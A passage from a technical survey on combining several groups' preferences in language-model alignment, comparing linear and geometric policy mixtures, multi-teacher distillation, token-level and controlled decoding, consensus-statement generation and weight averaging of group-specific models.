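A group with a tenth of the weight therefore gets at least a tenth of the expected reward that its own policy would give it. In the medical example, each group's own policy gives it an expected reward of 1.94, so the guarantee is half of that, 0.97, and the mixture gives it 1.06. The guarantee depends on where the developer sets zero on the reward scale. If each group's worst response scores zero, the guarantee applies to the group's gain over that response.

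The geometric mixture offers no such protection. Suppose the balanced answer isn't available and group 1 has a weight of 0.1. The linear mixture gives the cautious answer 10% of the time, while the geometric mixture gives it about once in 600 responses. Group 1 would need a weight of 0.36 there to get the cautious answer 10% of the time. The weights in a geometric mixture are exponents, not shares of the output, so a developer who sets them to population shares can almost eliminate a minority's preferred answer.

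The same arithmetic also preserves bad responses. If group 2's policy often gives an answer that group 1 finds intolerable, the linear mixture gives that answer at least w₂ times as often as group 2's policy does, and group 1 can't block it.

Whether this variety is a fault depends on the question. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having people choose collectively among probability distributions over responses. They argue that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any single answer leaves out relevant considerations on one side. They also describe a compromise in which a voting rule picks a few answers that together represent the voters, and the model lists them in one response. Each user then sees several views, whereas random sampling shows each user only one and is balanced only across many users.

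Drawing a group at random is also easy to implement. Only one model has to run for each response, and the system doesn't use the policies' probabilities, so the group policies can have different reference models, values of β or even vocabularies. If the system draws a new group at every turn of a conversation, its responses may contradict each other. Drawing once per conversation avoids this and keeps each group's share the same on average.

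The linear mixture also depends less on the scale of the rewards. Halving group 2's scores lowers the share of blunt answers only from 44% to 36%, because half of the responses still come from group 2's policy. In the equal-weight geometric mixture, the same change lowers the share from 11% to 5%.

### Do groups have a reason to misreport?

Under random dictatorship, a voter's ballot matters only if the system draws it, and then it alone decides the outcome, so naming anything other than their true favourite can only hurt the voter. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only ranking-based rule that gives voters no incentive to lie and never chooses an option that everybody ranks below some other option.

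With trained policies, this property holds only approximately. Because of the KL penalty, group 1's policy sometimes gives the balanced answer even though the group prefers the cautious one. If the group cares only about reward, it would gain from a policy that always gives the cautious answer. Its annotators can push the policy in that direction by always choosing the more cautious response, even where their choices would normally vary, because consistent choices produce large reward differences when a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to them.

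Group 1 can gain at most 0.03 by exaggerating, because its policy is already worth 1.94 out of a possible 2 and the system uses that policy only half the time. If the group also counts the KL penalty on the final mixture, the best misreport adds only about 0.005.

Groups have a much stronger incentive to exaggerate their scores under a geometric mixture, or under the weighted sum of rewards that leads to the same policy. If group 1 reports twice its true scores, its true expected reward rises from 1.39 to 1.63, while group 2's falls to 1.10. If group 1 exaggerates enough, it can get almost the full 2 points.

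The linear mixture limits the gain from misreporting only if the weights are fixed and each group's data affects only its own policy. If the developer calculates the weights from the groups' rewards, or infers group membership from the comparisons, misreporting can also change a group's weight or membership. The limit doesn't apply within a group either, because a group policy learns from all its members' comparisons together, so one member can exaggerate to move it away from what the others want.

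### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Statisticians face a similar choice when they combine several experts' probability forecasts. In their 1986 review of that literature, Christian Genest and James Zidek call the linear mixture a linear opinion pool and the geometric mixture a logarithmic opinion pool. The two pools differ in several ways that matter for group policies.

One difference appears when the developer adds a rule that applies to every group. Suppose a safety filter rejects all blunt answers. With the linear mixture, the result depends on what happens after a rejection:

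| After a rejection | Cautious | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: try again with the same group's policy | 44% | 56% |
| Linear: draw a new group | 79% | 21% |
| Geometric: either order of filtering and mixing | 12% | 88% |

If the system draws a new group after each rejection, group 2 loses most of its influence, because the filter rejects most of its policy's outputs. Resampling from group 2's policy instead preserves its share. The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the developer filters each group policy before mixing or the mixture afterwards. The order also doesn't matter for any reward that the developer adds equally for every group.

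The linear pool has the advantage when the same answer can be worded in several ways. Its probability for any set of responses is the average of the groups' probabilities for that set, so the result is the same whether the developer counts two wordings as one answer or two. The logarithmic pool combines the probabilities of each exact text. Suppose group 1's policy puts the warning first in 99% of its balanced answers, while group 2's puts it last in 99% of them. Each version is then unlikely under one of the two policies, and the balanced answer's probability under the logarithmic pool drops from 79% to 42%. This drop reflects a real disagreement if the groups care about the order, but if the difference is an accident of separate training runs, the pool needlessly makes a good compromise less likely.

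Linear and geometric mixtures also respond differently to a policy that has no useful information about a prompt. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case with ten possible responses, one of them correct. An expert policy has a weight of 0.9, and the remaining policies choose uniformly at random. If the expert gives the correct response 99% of the time, the geometric mixture gives it 98% of the time and the linear mixture 90%. The geometric mixture does better whenever the expert's probability of a correct response is above about 76%. Similarly, when a community has no view on a topic, a linear mixture still draws that community's share of the responses from a policy that reflects nobody's preferences.

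A badly wrong policy does more damage in a geometric mixture than in a linear one. Di and colleagues prove that even a policy with a small weight can push the geometric mixture's probability of correct responses arbitrarily close to zero, whereas the linear mixture always keeps the expert's weighted contribution. In their example, the other policy would have to give the correct response a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ to halve that response's share of the geometric mixture. A policy that gives each token of a 20-token answer a one-in-eight chance reaches about that probability. The linear mixture would still give the correct response 89% of the time.

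Length can hurt the geometric mixture even when no policy is badly wrong. In another of their examples, every token is *a* or *b*, and the correct first token is *a*. The expert, again with a weight of 0.9, chooses *a* first 99% of the time. After *a*, it strongly favours one token at each step, but after *b* it chooses uniformly. The other policy always chooses uniformly. The linear mixture starts with *a* 94% of the time, whatever the length. The geometric mixture starts with *a* 98% of the time for a single token but 85% for 40 tokens, and from 68 tokens it starts with *b* more often than with *a*. Each long response that starts with *b* is unlikely, but the exponent of 0.9 makes unlikely responses relatively more probable, and the number of responses that start with *b* doubles with every added token.

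### Inferring groups and limiting the worst regret

Both pools need weights and group policies, and a developer without group labels has neither. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, infer the groups and train their policies together. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each group. This probability is proportional to the group's estimated size times the probability that its current policy assigns to the annotator's choices.
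2. Set each group's size to the average of these probabilities, and retrain every group policy with DPO. An annotator who belongs to group 1 with probability 0.7 counts 0.7 towards that group's policy.

They then look for a single policy that minimises the largest regret of any group. This is the same kind of goal as MPO's, except that regret here is the shortfall in expected reward, without the KL penalty.

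The first version of the paper, from May 2024, uses a linear mixture of the group policies and chooses its weights by solving a game. The developer picks the weights, and an opponent picks the group whose regret counts. Solving the game requires no further training, only a table of how much each group loses under every other group's policy, which the developer can estimate from the policies' log-probabilities.

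The resulting weights don't follow group sizes. With the original scores in the medical example, each group gets half the draws. If group 2's scores fall by half, group 1 gets 65%, because it now has more to lose from the other group's policy. A group could therefore raise its share by exaggerating its scores. Fixed weights would prevent this.

The revised paper presents the linear mixture only in an appendix, as one of three options. The main algorithm trains a new policy against the groups' regrets, which requires generating and scoring fresh responses throughout training. A lighter variant, used in the reported experiments, trains a new policy with DPO and adjusts each group's weight during training. Neither of these two methods is restricted to a linear mixture, so both can learn compromises that the group policies rarely produce.

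The experiments used Mistral 7B and simulated annotators. In the first dataset, 1,500 annotators answered opinion-survey questions according to the real answer distributions of Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. In the second, annotators had one of three invented personalities and each made a single choice between phrases. The table shows the largest regret of any group:

| Method | Opinion survey | Personalities |
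|---|---|---|
| Lighter minimax-regret variant | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO model on pooled data | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Drawing a group policy with equal probability | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Equal-probability sampling did worst on both datasets. On the personality data, every group had more regret under sampling than under pooled DPO, which is consistent with the weakness of linear mixtures in the medical example. Chidambaram and colleagues say their method almost halves regret on that dataset, which is true relative to sampling, but the reduction relative to pooled DPO is 17%. They don't report results for a linear mixture with optimised weights, so the experiments don't show how much of sampling's regret came from the equal weights.

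The regrets are for the groups that the algorithm inferred, which may not match the real ones. The personality results list four groups, although the data came from three personalities. Two of those personalities were exact opposites, which are particularly hard to separate because, when the opposing groups are equally large, one comparison per person produces the same data as random choice. Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices among three or more responses can solve this problem under some conditions on the data. With three-way choices, the best inferred policy for each personality predicted 58% to 63% of preferences correctly, compared with 71% to 77% for policies trained with the true labels.

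### Which average a single student learns

A developer who doesn't want to store and run K policies can distil them into one model by training a student model to reproduce the behaviour of the group policies, which serve as its teachers. The loss function determines which mixture of their behaviours the student learns.

The simplest approach is to collect responses from all the teachers in proportion to their weights and train the student to imitate them. This minimises

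Σ_k w_k · KL(π_k ‖ π) = KL(m ‖ π) + Σ_k w_k · KL(π_k ‖ m)

The last term doesn't depend on the student's policy π, so the best student is the linear mixture m. The alternative is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teachers score its tokens. The usual loss reverses the order of the policies in each divergence:

Σ_k w_k · KL(π ‖ π_k)

Multiplying this by β gives the groups' weighted regret, which is lowest at the geometric mixture. In the medical example, a student that imitates pooled samples would learn to give the balanced answer 12% of the time, and one that trains on its own samples would give it 79% of the time. Di and colleagues prove both results and give algorithms that approach each target as training continues.

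On-policy distillation is related to training on combined rewards. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) rewrites distillation from a teacher as maximising a reward under a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy. With several group policies, the reward for a response is the weighted sum of β · log(π_k/π_ref) over the groups. Each of these terms equals that group's own reward apart from a constant, so the student solves the same problem as a PPO run on the weighted sum of group rewards, with the group policies as reward models.

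A student that has learned the linear mixture in effect samples a group as it generates each response. Di and colleagues show that the student's next-token probabilities are an average of the teachers' probabilities, weighted by how likely each teacher is to have generated the text so far. If only group 1's policy would generate a particular opening, almost all the weight is on group 1 after that opening, so the rest of the response stays consistent with it.

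Choosing a group policy at random therefore has different effects in training and in use. If the developer draws a random group policy to score each of the student's responses, the average loss is still Σ w_k · KL(π ‖ π_k), and the student learns the geometric mixture. Drawing a random group policy to answer each user produces the linear mixture.

The result also depends on how the developer calculates the gradient. Some implementations treat the student's sampled text as fixed and only match the next token at each position. With several teachers, the student then learns a rescaled product of their next-token probabilities. The exact geometric mixture also depends on how well the teachers agree on everything that could follow each token.

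### Separate domains or the same prompts

Most 2026 reports on on-policy distillation with several teachers give each teacher its own domain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) merges an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks with an expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation, and the type of task determines which expert scores a response. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, *Domain-Routed Delta Optimization for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) describe similar arrangements. Each prompt's only teacher has all the weight, so both losses lead to that teacher's policy. The domains can still interfere because they update the same parameters, but the student never has to compromise between two answers to the same prompt.

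A few methods use several teachers on the same prompt. *ProteinOPD* (2026) trains a protein-design model on a rescaled geometric mean of teachers for competing objectives.

*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of weighting three teachers, for mathematics, code and following instructions. The paper's own method, TrustMOPD, gives more weight at each token to teachers whose predictions differ unusually strongly from the reference model's. The table shows average benchmark scores over five runs. Using each teacher on its own domain raised the student's score from 24.89 to 30.52.

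| How the teachers share the weight | Prompts needing one skill | Mostly prompts combining skills |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher, chosen by domain label | 30.18 | Not applicable |
| Equal weights at every token | 27.95 | 27.65 |
| TrustMOPD | 30.04 | 30.41 |

Equal weights achieved about half of the possible improvement. This suggests that fixed weights can work poorly when some teachers know little about a task, but it is weak evidence about groups with conflicting values. These teachers differ in skill, the benchmarks have agreed standards of success, and no teacher scored more than 1.3 points below the starting model on another teacher's domain. With group policies, TrustMOPD's rule would give a group more weight on topics where its preferences are unusually strong compared with its preferences on other topics. This would reduce the influence of groups with no view, but it could also give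 more weight to a policy that differs strongly from the reference because of a training error.

*CHORUS* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has two teachers and a student attempt the same hardware-testing tasks. A simulator scores the attempts, and the student learns from the better teacher only if that teacher's best attempt beats the student's best. In a single training run, the pass rate rose from 85.5% to 88.0%, while the same number of further reinforcement learning steps left it at 85.1%. The method works because all the models have the same measurable goal. When two groups disagree about what a good answer is, a simulator can't determine which teacher is better, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each group.

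## Mixing next-token probabilities during generation

A developer who has the group policies can also combine them while generating an answer, without training a student model. Multi-objective decoding, a method from Shi and colleagues, multiplies the policies' next-token probabilities. The developer can change the weight given to each policy at any time, but the output distribution can differ greatly from the geometric mixture over whole responses.

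### One token at a time

For group policies trained with a KL penalty, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Load all K group policies and choose weights that add up to one.
2. Give every policy the same prompt and the same text generated so far.
3. Have each policy compute a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. For each token, multiply each policy's log-probability by its group's weight and add up the results.
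5. Append the token with the highest total to the text, and return to step 2 until that token is the end marker.

Suppose group 1's policy gives the next word "may" a probability of 0.8 and "will" 0.2, while group 2's policy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are √(0.8 · 0.3) = 0.49 and √(0.2 · 0.7) = 0.37, so the algorithm chooses "may". A developer who wants varied answers can rescale the products to sum to 1 and sample from them, which gives "may" 57% of the time. Both policies then continue from the chosen word, even if one of them gave the other word a higher probability.

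Step 4 adds up the policies' scores for each token, so the policies must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture. All K policies must be in memory, and each token takes K forward passes instead of one. Shi and colleagues save memory by storing the policies as low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to one shared model, but each adapter still needs its own forward pass.

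### Disagreements that come later

Suppose two groups' policies both give the first tokens *a* and *b* a probability of 0.5 each. After *a*, group 1's policy gives two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and group 2's policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After *b*, the policies are identical.

Both policies give *a* a probability of 0.5 as the first token, so the token-level mixture does too. In the whole-response mixture with equal weights, each of the two responses that start with *a* has a geometric mean of √(0.45 · 0.05) = 0.15 before rescaling, for a total of 0.30. The responses that start with *b* still total 0.50, so rescaling gives *a* a probability of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375.

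The results differ because token-level mixing rescales at every step, while the whole-response mixture rescales once, over all finished responses. After *a*, the products for the two second tokens are 0.3 each, which add up to only 0.6 because the policies disagree. Token-level mixing scales them back up to 1. In the whole-response mixture, responses that contain disagreement lose probability to those that don't. If the policies disagreed in the same way about five successive tokens after *a*, the whole-response mixture would start with *a* only 7% of the time, while the token-level mixture would still do so half the time.

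The medical example shows how much this can matter. If the cautious, blunt and balanced answers all start with different words, and the policies agree about everything after the first word, both mixtures give the same result. But suppose the cautious and blunt answers both start with "The", while the balanced one starts with "Although". Each group's policy then starts with "The" 88% of the time, so the token-level mixture does too:

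| | Cautious / blunt / balanced | Regret, each group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response mixture | 0.107 / 0.107 / 0.787 | 0.47 |
| Token-level mixture, different first words | 0.107 / 0.107 / 0.787 | 0.47 |
| Token-level mixture, shared "The" | 0.440 / 0.440 / 0.119 | 0.73 |
| Reference policy | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.59 |

With the shared first word, token-level mixing gives the same probabilities as drawing a group at random. Always choosing the most probable token would be even worse, because the model would never give the balanced answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance. The loss is often smaller than in this example. When Hamidieh and colleagues merged attribute policies token by token, the results were mostly close to those from training on the combined reward.

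### The missing value function

The correction depends on how well the policies agree about what can follow. Let s be the text so far and z any way of completing it, and define

A(s) = Σ_z Π_k π_k(z given s)^(w_k)

A(s) is 1 if the policies agree about every completion and smaller otherwise. To find how often the whole-response mixture starts with s, add up its probabilities for all responses that start with s. The result is

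Π_k π_k(s)^(w_k) · A(s) / S

where S is the sum from the earlier regret formula, and equals A for an empty text. Dividing this expression for s followed by a token t by the same expression for s alone gives the correct next-token probability:

π*(t given s) = Π_k π_k(t given s)^(w_k) · A(s, t) / A(s)

Token-level mixing leaves out A(s, t). In the first example, A is 0.6 after *a* and 1 after *b*, so the correct probability of *a* is 0.5 · 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375. In the medical example, A is 0.037 after "The" and 1 after "Although".

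In log form, the correct rule adds V(s, t)/β to each token's averaged log-probability, where V = β · log A is the value function of the text so far. The negative of V is the lowest average regret that any way of continuing the text can achieve.

The correction is necessary because a group policy's probability for a token depends on how good the answer will be for that group if the same policy writes the rest. "The" is a good start for each group if that group's own policy continues the answer. The compromise policy has to write one continuation for both groups, so "The" is a worse start than either policy's probability suggests.

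In principle, a developer can compute A by working backwards from finished responses, where A equals 1. This is infeasible for long responses because there are too many possible texts, so practical methods estimate the correction.

### Estimating the correction

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how token-level and whole-response scores can differ, using GPT-2, a small, old language model. They combined its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find people who fit both. They generated 200 completions with the token-level product and scored each one both ways. The token-level scores were too high for "a great guy", which starts with words that are common after either prompt, and too low for "Carl Sagan". As a check, they asked GPT-2 for a favourite "physicist and author". The probabilities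 under this prompt correlated strongly with the whole-response scores (0.958) but hardly at all with the token-level scores (0.090).

Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, generates several partial responses in parallel. At each step, it extends each response with a token from the token-level mixture and multiplies that response's weight by what the products summed to before rescaling. In the first example, responses starting with *a* have a weight of 0.6 and those starting with *b* have a weight of 1. Half of the responses start with each token, so *a* gets 0.3 out of 0.8, which is correct. When the weights become too uneven, the algorithm drops some low-weight responses and copies high-weight ones.

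The result approaches the exact mixture as the number of partial responses grows. Chan and colleagues mostly used ten, which multiplies the number of forward passes by ten. With so few, the algorithm can also miss good answers, because it lowers a response's weight only after the disagreement appears. In the medical example, all ten responses would start with "The" 28% of the time, and reweighting could not then recover the balanced answer.

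The method can combine models with different tokenizers by converting their predictions into probabilities for bytes. It can also use rules other than the product, including the minimum. A developer who kept the reward models could therefore use it to approximate the policy proportional to min_k Z_k · π_k, which is optimal when each response's reward is its lowest score from any group.

Chan and colleagues tested pairs of prompts or models on five tasks, such as mathematics problems and database queries. Taking the product or minimum of the probabilities generally gave more correct answers than averaging them, and more accurate sampling usually improved the product and minimum results further. These tasks have agreed answers, so the gains don't show how the rules would treat groups that disagree about what makes a good answer.

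Controlled decoding takes a different approach and replaces the group policies with learned value functions. For each group, the developer trains a network to predict the final reward from a partial response, assuming that the reference policy writes the rest. The training data are responses from the reference policy, and the target for every partial response is the finished response's score. During generation, the developer chooses a continuation t of the text s with probability proportional to

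π_ref(t given s) · exp(Σ_k w_k · v_k(s, t) / β)

where v_k is group k's predicted reward. In the medical example, the reference policy gives the cautious and blunt answers equally often after "The", so each group's predicted reward is 1. After "Although" it is 1.5. The formula then gives the balanced answer 79% of the time, as it should.

The formula generally isn't exact, because the compromise policy, not the reference policy, will write the rest of the response. If most completions of a partial response are poor but a few are excellent for everyone, the average prediction is too low, since a good policy would steer towards the excellent ones. The exact value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β), where R is the combined reward of the finished response. Like the reward route, controlled decoding needs reward models, but it applies them during generation instead of training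 a policy on them.

### How token-level mixing performed

In their main test, Shi and colleagues used three attributes rather than groups of people. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a dialogue dataset to get the reference policy, and used PPO to train one policy each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Public reward models scored the answers both during training and on 2,000 test prompts.

With equal weights, token-level mixing had an average reward of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for weight interpolation, which is the 12.8% improvement that Shi and colleagues report. The percentage depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. If every score were one point higher, the same difference would be an improvement of less than 4%.

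Their data also make it possible to calculate what drawing one of the three policies at random would have achieved, because its expected reward is the weighted average of theirs. The table shows the combined reward for five of the ten mixed weightings:

| Weights: helpful / harmless / humorous | Token-level mixing | Weight interpolation | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
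| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.06 |

Weight interpolation did better than token-level mixing at three of the ten weightings, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. At equal weights, token-level mixing was only slightly better than a random draw. Its lowest score on any attribute was 0.15, compared with 0.22 for interpolation and 0.31 for the random draw, so it would rank last under max-min welfare on these raw scales.

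Retraining with PPO on the weighted sum of rewards did better than token-level mixing at trading off harmlessness against humour, but generally did worse at summarising Reddit posts with rewards for quality and faithfulness. No policy can score higher on the combined objective than its exact optimum, so in the summarising task either the PPO runs stopped short of the optimum or token-level mixing gained reward by moving further from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure that distance because their method picks one token at each step and doesn't define a sampling policy.

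Another experiment combined a seven-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. With about three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the coding score was 45.1, compared with 41.7 for that model alone. With equal weights, the score was 22.0, lower than that of any of the three models alone. Picking one model at random to write each whole answer could not give an expected score below that of the worst model.

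The weights can be negative. Combining a helpfulness policy and a harmlessness policy with weights of 5 and −4 gave a harmlessness score of −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness policy alone. A developer who lets users set the weights therefore needs to restrict their range, because a negative weight on a safety policy steers generation toward harmful answers.

### Max-min decoding

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use value functions to protect whichever objective is doing worst. They mix predicted rewards, with weights that the algorithm recalculates throughout the response:

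1. Sample several candidate continuations from the reference policy, typically 16 candidates of 16 tokens each.
2. Predict the final reward of every candidate for every objective.
3. Find the weights that minimise the logarithm of the average of exp(Σ w_k · v_k / β) over the candidates. This shifts weight towards objectives with low predicted rewards.
4. Append the candidate with the highest weighted prediction and repeat.

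Step 3 swaps the maximum and minimum, as MPO does, but solves the resulting problem separately for each piece of text. The weights therefore differ between prompts. This is inefficient for the groups' average values but may suit uses where every answer has to be acceptable.

The published formula for step 3 also multiplies each candidate's term by the candidate's probability under the reference policy. The candidates are already sampled from that policy, so the formula counts this probability twice, and with 16-token candidates, one of them may dominate the calculation.

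The tests used Gemma-2-2B-it, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives in the main comparison. Max-min decoding had a higher worst-case reward than rewarded soups, token-level mixing and value-guided decoding with equal weights. Son and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer's lower score on the two objectives beat that of the reference policy's answer:

| Method | Worst-case win rate |
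|---|---|
| Max-min decoding | 59.1% |
| A model fine-tuned on max-min decoding's answers | 57.9% |
| Value-guided decoding, equal weights | 57.6% |
| GRPO on the equally weighted reward | 54.6% |
| DPO on preferences from the equally weighted reward | 52.8% |

Recalculating the weights gave a win rate only 1.5 points higher than equal weights did. If the judge assessed all 1,024 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is also about 1.5 points. The comparison with training is hard to interpret because the KL divergence from the reference was 336 for the GRPO model and 0.5 for the DPO model.

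Max-min decoding took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 0.32 for the reference policy. The fine-tuned model was as fast as the reference and kept most of the benefit, so a developer could use max-min decoding once to generate training data. Another test used up to ten values as objectives, such as autonomy and the right to life. Max-min decoding consistently outperformed equal weights, but both methods did worse as the number of values increased.

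### Personalised decoding

Drift, the method of Kim and colleagues, adjusts a large model's next-token scores to suit one user and has no stated welfare objective across several people. A smaller model predicts the next token once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction for each attribute, such as being emotional. Drift multiplies the difference between each attribute's prediction and the neutral one by the user's coefficient for that attribute, then adds the results to the large model's scores.

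Kim and colleagues find the coefficients by comparing the user's chosen and rejected responses. If an instruction to be concise raises the probability of the chosen responses more than the rejected ones, conciseness gets a positive coefficient. They start with 41 attributes and keep seven for generation, so the small model makes eight predictions per token. They report 70% accuracy in predicting choices from 50 examples, better than a reward model trained on 500.

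The tests covered synthetic personas, whose choices GPT-4 made, and six real users from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Kim and colleagues scored generated text with reward models trained on the personas' choices, because they couldn't ask the original annotators to judge new answers.

A developer could extend Drift to groups by averaging the groups' coefficients, and the number of predictions per token would not grow with the number of groups. However, Drift gives every user's coefficients the same overall size, so a group with weak preferences would influence the average as much as one with strong preferences. Because Drift works token by token, it also ignores later disagreements.

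### Consensus statements

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) constructs a statement for people who disagree about a political issue. Each person's policy is a language model prompted with that person's written opinion.

One method lists all statements in a limited tree of tokens, takes a statement's probability under a person's policy as that person's utility, and finds the lottery over statements that maximises the product of expected utilities. It then gets each next-token probability by adding the lottery's probabilities for all statements that continue with that token. This avoids the gap between tokens and whole responses, but the number of statements grows exponentially with length. The numerical test used a synthetic tree with three choices at each of four steps, giving 81 statements.

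Blair and Larson prove that the lottery is in the *ex-ante core*. This means that if a coalition could allocate a share of the probability equal to its share of the people, it could not make one member better off than under the lottery without making another member worse off. To handle longer texts, they restrict the tree to fewer statements, so the guarantee covers only those statements.

Using probabilities as utilities has a drawback because a KL-trained policy's probabilities grow exponentially with reward. In the medical example, this makes the balanced answer look poor to both groups, so the lottery would choose only between the cautious and blunt answers.

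The other method searches for a single statement whose lowest log-probability under any person's policy is as high as possible. For KL-trained policies, this is equivalent to minimising the largest regret, because always giving statement y has a regret of −β · log π_k(y) for group k. The search either keeps the four best partial statements at each step or looks four tokens ahead before choosing the next token.

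They compared the methods on three issues from the dataset of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes group statements and refines them through critiques and votes. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a policy gives the statement's tokens higher probabilities. The table shows the perplexity under the policy of the worst-served person, averaged over the three issues:

| Method | Worst-case perplexity |
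|---|---|
| Search with four partial statements | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with Llama 3.1 8B | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

The search methods had a large advantage because they used the same model as the test and optimised nearly the same quantity it measured. The original Habermas Machine statements came from a different model, which alone could raise their perplexity under Llama.

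Blair and Larson also checked whether these probabilities reflect human opinions, using 42 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. The correlation with the ratings rose as the prompt included more of each person's written opinion, but they describe it as somewhat low even with the full text. A statement that scores well for every simulated participant may therefore be unacceptable to some of the real participants.

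## Averaging the weights of group-specific models

Token-level mixing has to run every group policy for every token. Weight interpolation avoids this by merging the models themselves. If θ_k is the list of all the parameters in group k's model, the developer computes

θ = λ₁ · θ₁ + … + λ_K · θ_K

with non-negative coefficients that add up to one, and serves the single model with parameters θ. With equal coefficients, a parameter that is 0.30 in group 1's model and 0.40 in group 2's becomes 0.35.

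Weight averaging depends on the models staying close to a common starting point. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging networks trained separately from scratch generally fails.

### Making a rewarded soup

A rewarded soup averages the weights of copies of one starting model that differ only in the reward they were trained on. Rame and colleagues choose the coefficients by comparing candidate averages on validation prompts. This requires no further training, only generating responses from each candidate.

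The developer can choose how to compare the candidates, for example by the weighted sum of the groups' average rewards or by the lowest average reward of any group. The second standard lets the developer pursue max-min welfare with a soup, without a separate algorithm. Merging uses only the models' parameters, but comparing the candidates requires reward models or new human judgments.

The search becomes harder as the number of groups grows. If every coefficient is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible sets for three groups, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. With many groups, a developer can test only a small sample of the possible sets.

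### Linear mode connectivity and Pareto optimality

Rame and colleagues base the method on two working hypotheses, which they support with experiments but don't prove in general. One is linear mode connectivity. Writing V_k(θ) for group k's expected reward under the model with parameters θ, it requires for every group k and every set of coefficients that

V_k(λ₁ · θ₁ + … + λ_K · θ_K) ≥ λ₁ · V_k(θ₁) + … + λ_K · V_k(θ_K)

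The right-hand side is what group k would get on average if the developer drew one of the models at random with probabilities λ. Linear mode connectivity therefore means that the averaged model serves every group at least as well as the random draw.

In the language experiments by Rame and colleagues, the averaged models lay above the straight line between the two specialised ones. But the helpfulness, harmlessness and humour scores that Shi and colleagues published for their averaged models don't fit the hypothesis. At each of their ten mixed weightings, the averaged model scored lower than the random draw on at least one of the three attributes. Some of the gaps are tiny, but with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 the averaged model's harmlessness score was −0.55, compared with −0.28 for the random draw. Its higher helpfulness made up for this, and its weighted total was higher than the random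 draw's at seven of the ten weightings. An averaged model can therefore do well on the total while giving some parties less than a random draw would.

The other hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is that for every outcome on the Pareto frontier, some averaged model reaches it. Nobody knows the true frontier for a large network, so Rame and colleagues define it relative to the models that the same training procedure can produce. In practice, they compare soups with models retrained on weighted sums of the rewards. Their frontier does not subtract the KL penalty from the rewards, so it differs from the frontier of regularised values on which every point is a geometric mixture.

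If Pareto optimality holds, then for any weighted sum of the rewards, some set of coefficients gives the best model. The hypothesis doesn't imply that these coefficients equal the reward weights.

### The quadratic case

Both hypotheses hold exactly in a simple model of training. Suppose group k's reward falls with the squared distance from its own model:

V_k(θ) = V_k(θ_k) − η_k · ‖θ − θ_k‖²

The number η_k measures how quickly group k loses reward as the parameters move away from θ_k. Such a function curves downwards everywhere, so its value at an average is at least the average of its values, which is linear mode connectivity. To find the best model for reward weights w_k, set the derivative of Σ w_k · V_k to zero. The solution is an average of the group models with coefficients

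λ_k = w_k · η_k / Σ_j w_j · η_j

The coefficients equal the reward weights only if every group has the same η. Suppose there are two equally weighted groups whose models are one unit apart, with η₁ = 4 and η₂ = 1. With equal coefficients, group 1 loses 1 point and group 2 loses 0.25, for an average loss of 0.625. The best coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2, which reduce the average loss to 0.40.

In a real network, a group's reward is more sensitive to some parameters than to others, and the pattern differs between groups. The best coefficient then differs from one parameter to the next, but a soup uses the same coefficient for all of them. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss for two rewards, assuming that both are still quadratic and that the parameters don't interact. The bound depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to the same parameter. If each group's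 reward is 1 under its own model and 0 under the other group's, and the weights are equal, the bound simplifies to

¼ · ((M − 1) / (M + 1))²

The soup's average reward in this case is 0.75. The best possible model could score at most 0.78 if M is 2 and 0.92 if M is 10. The guarantee therefore weakens as the groups' rewards come to depend on different parameters.

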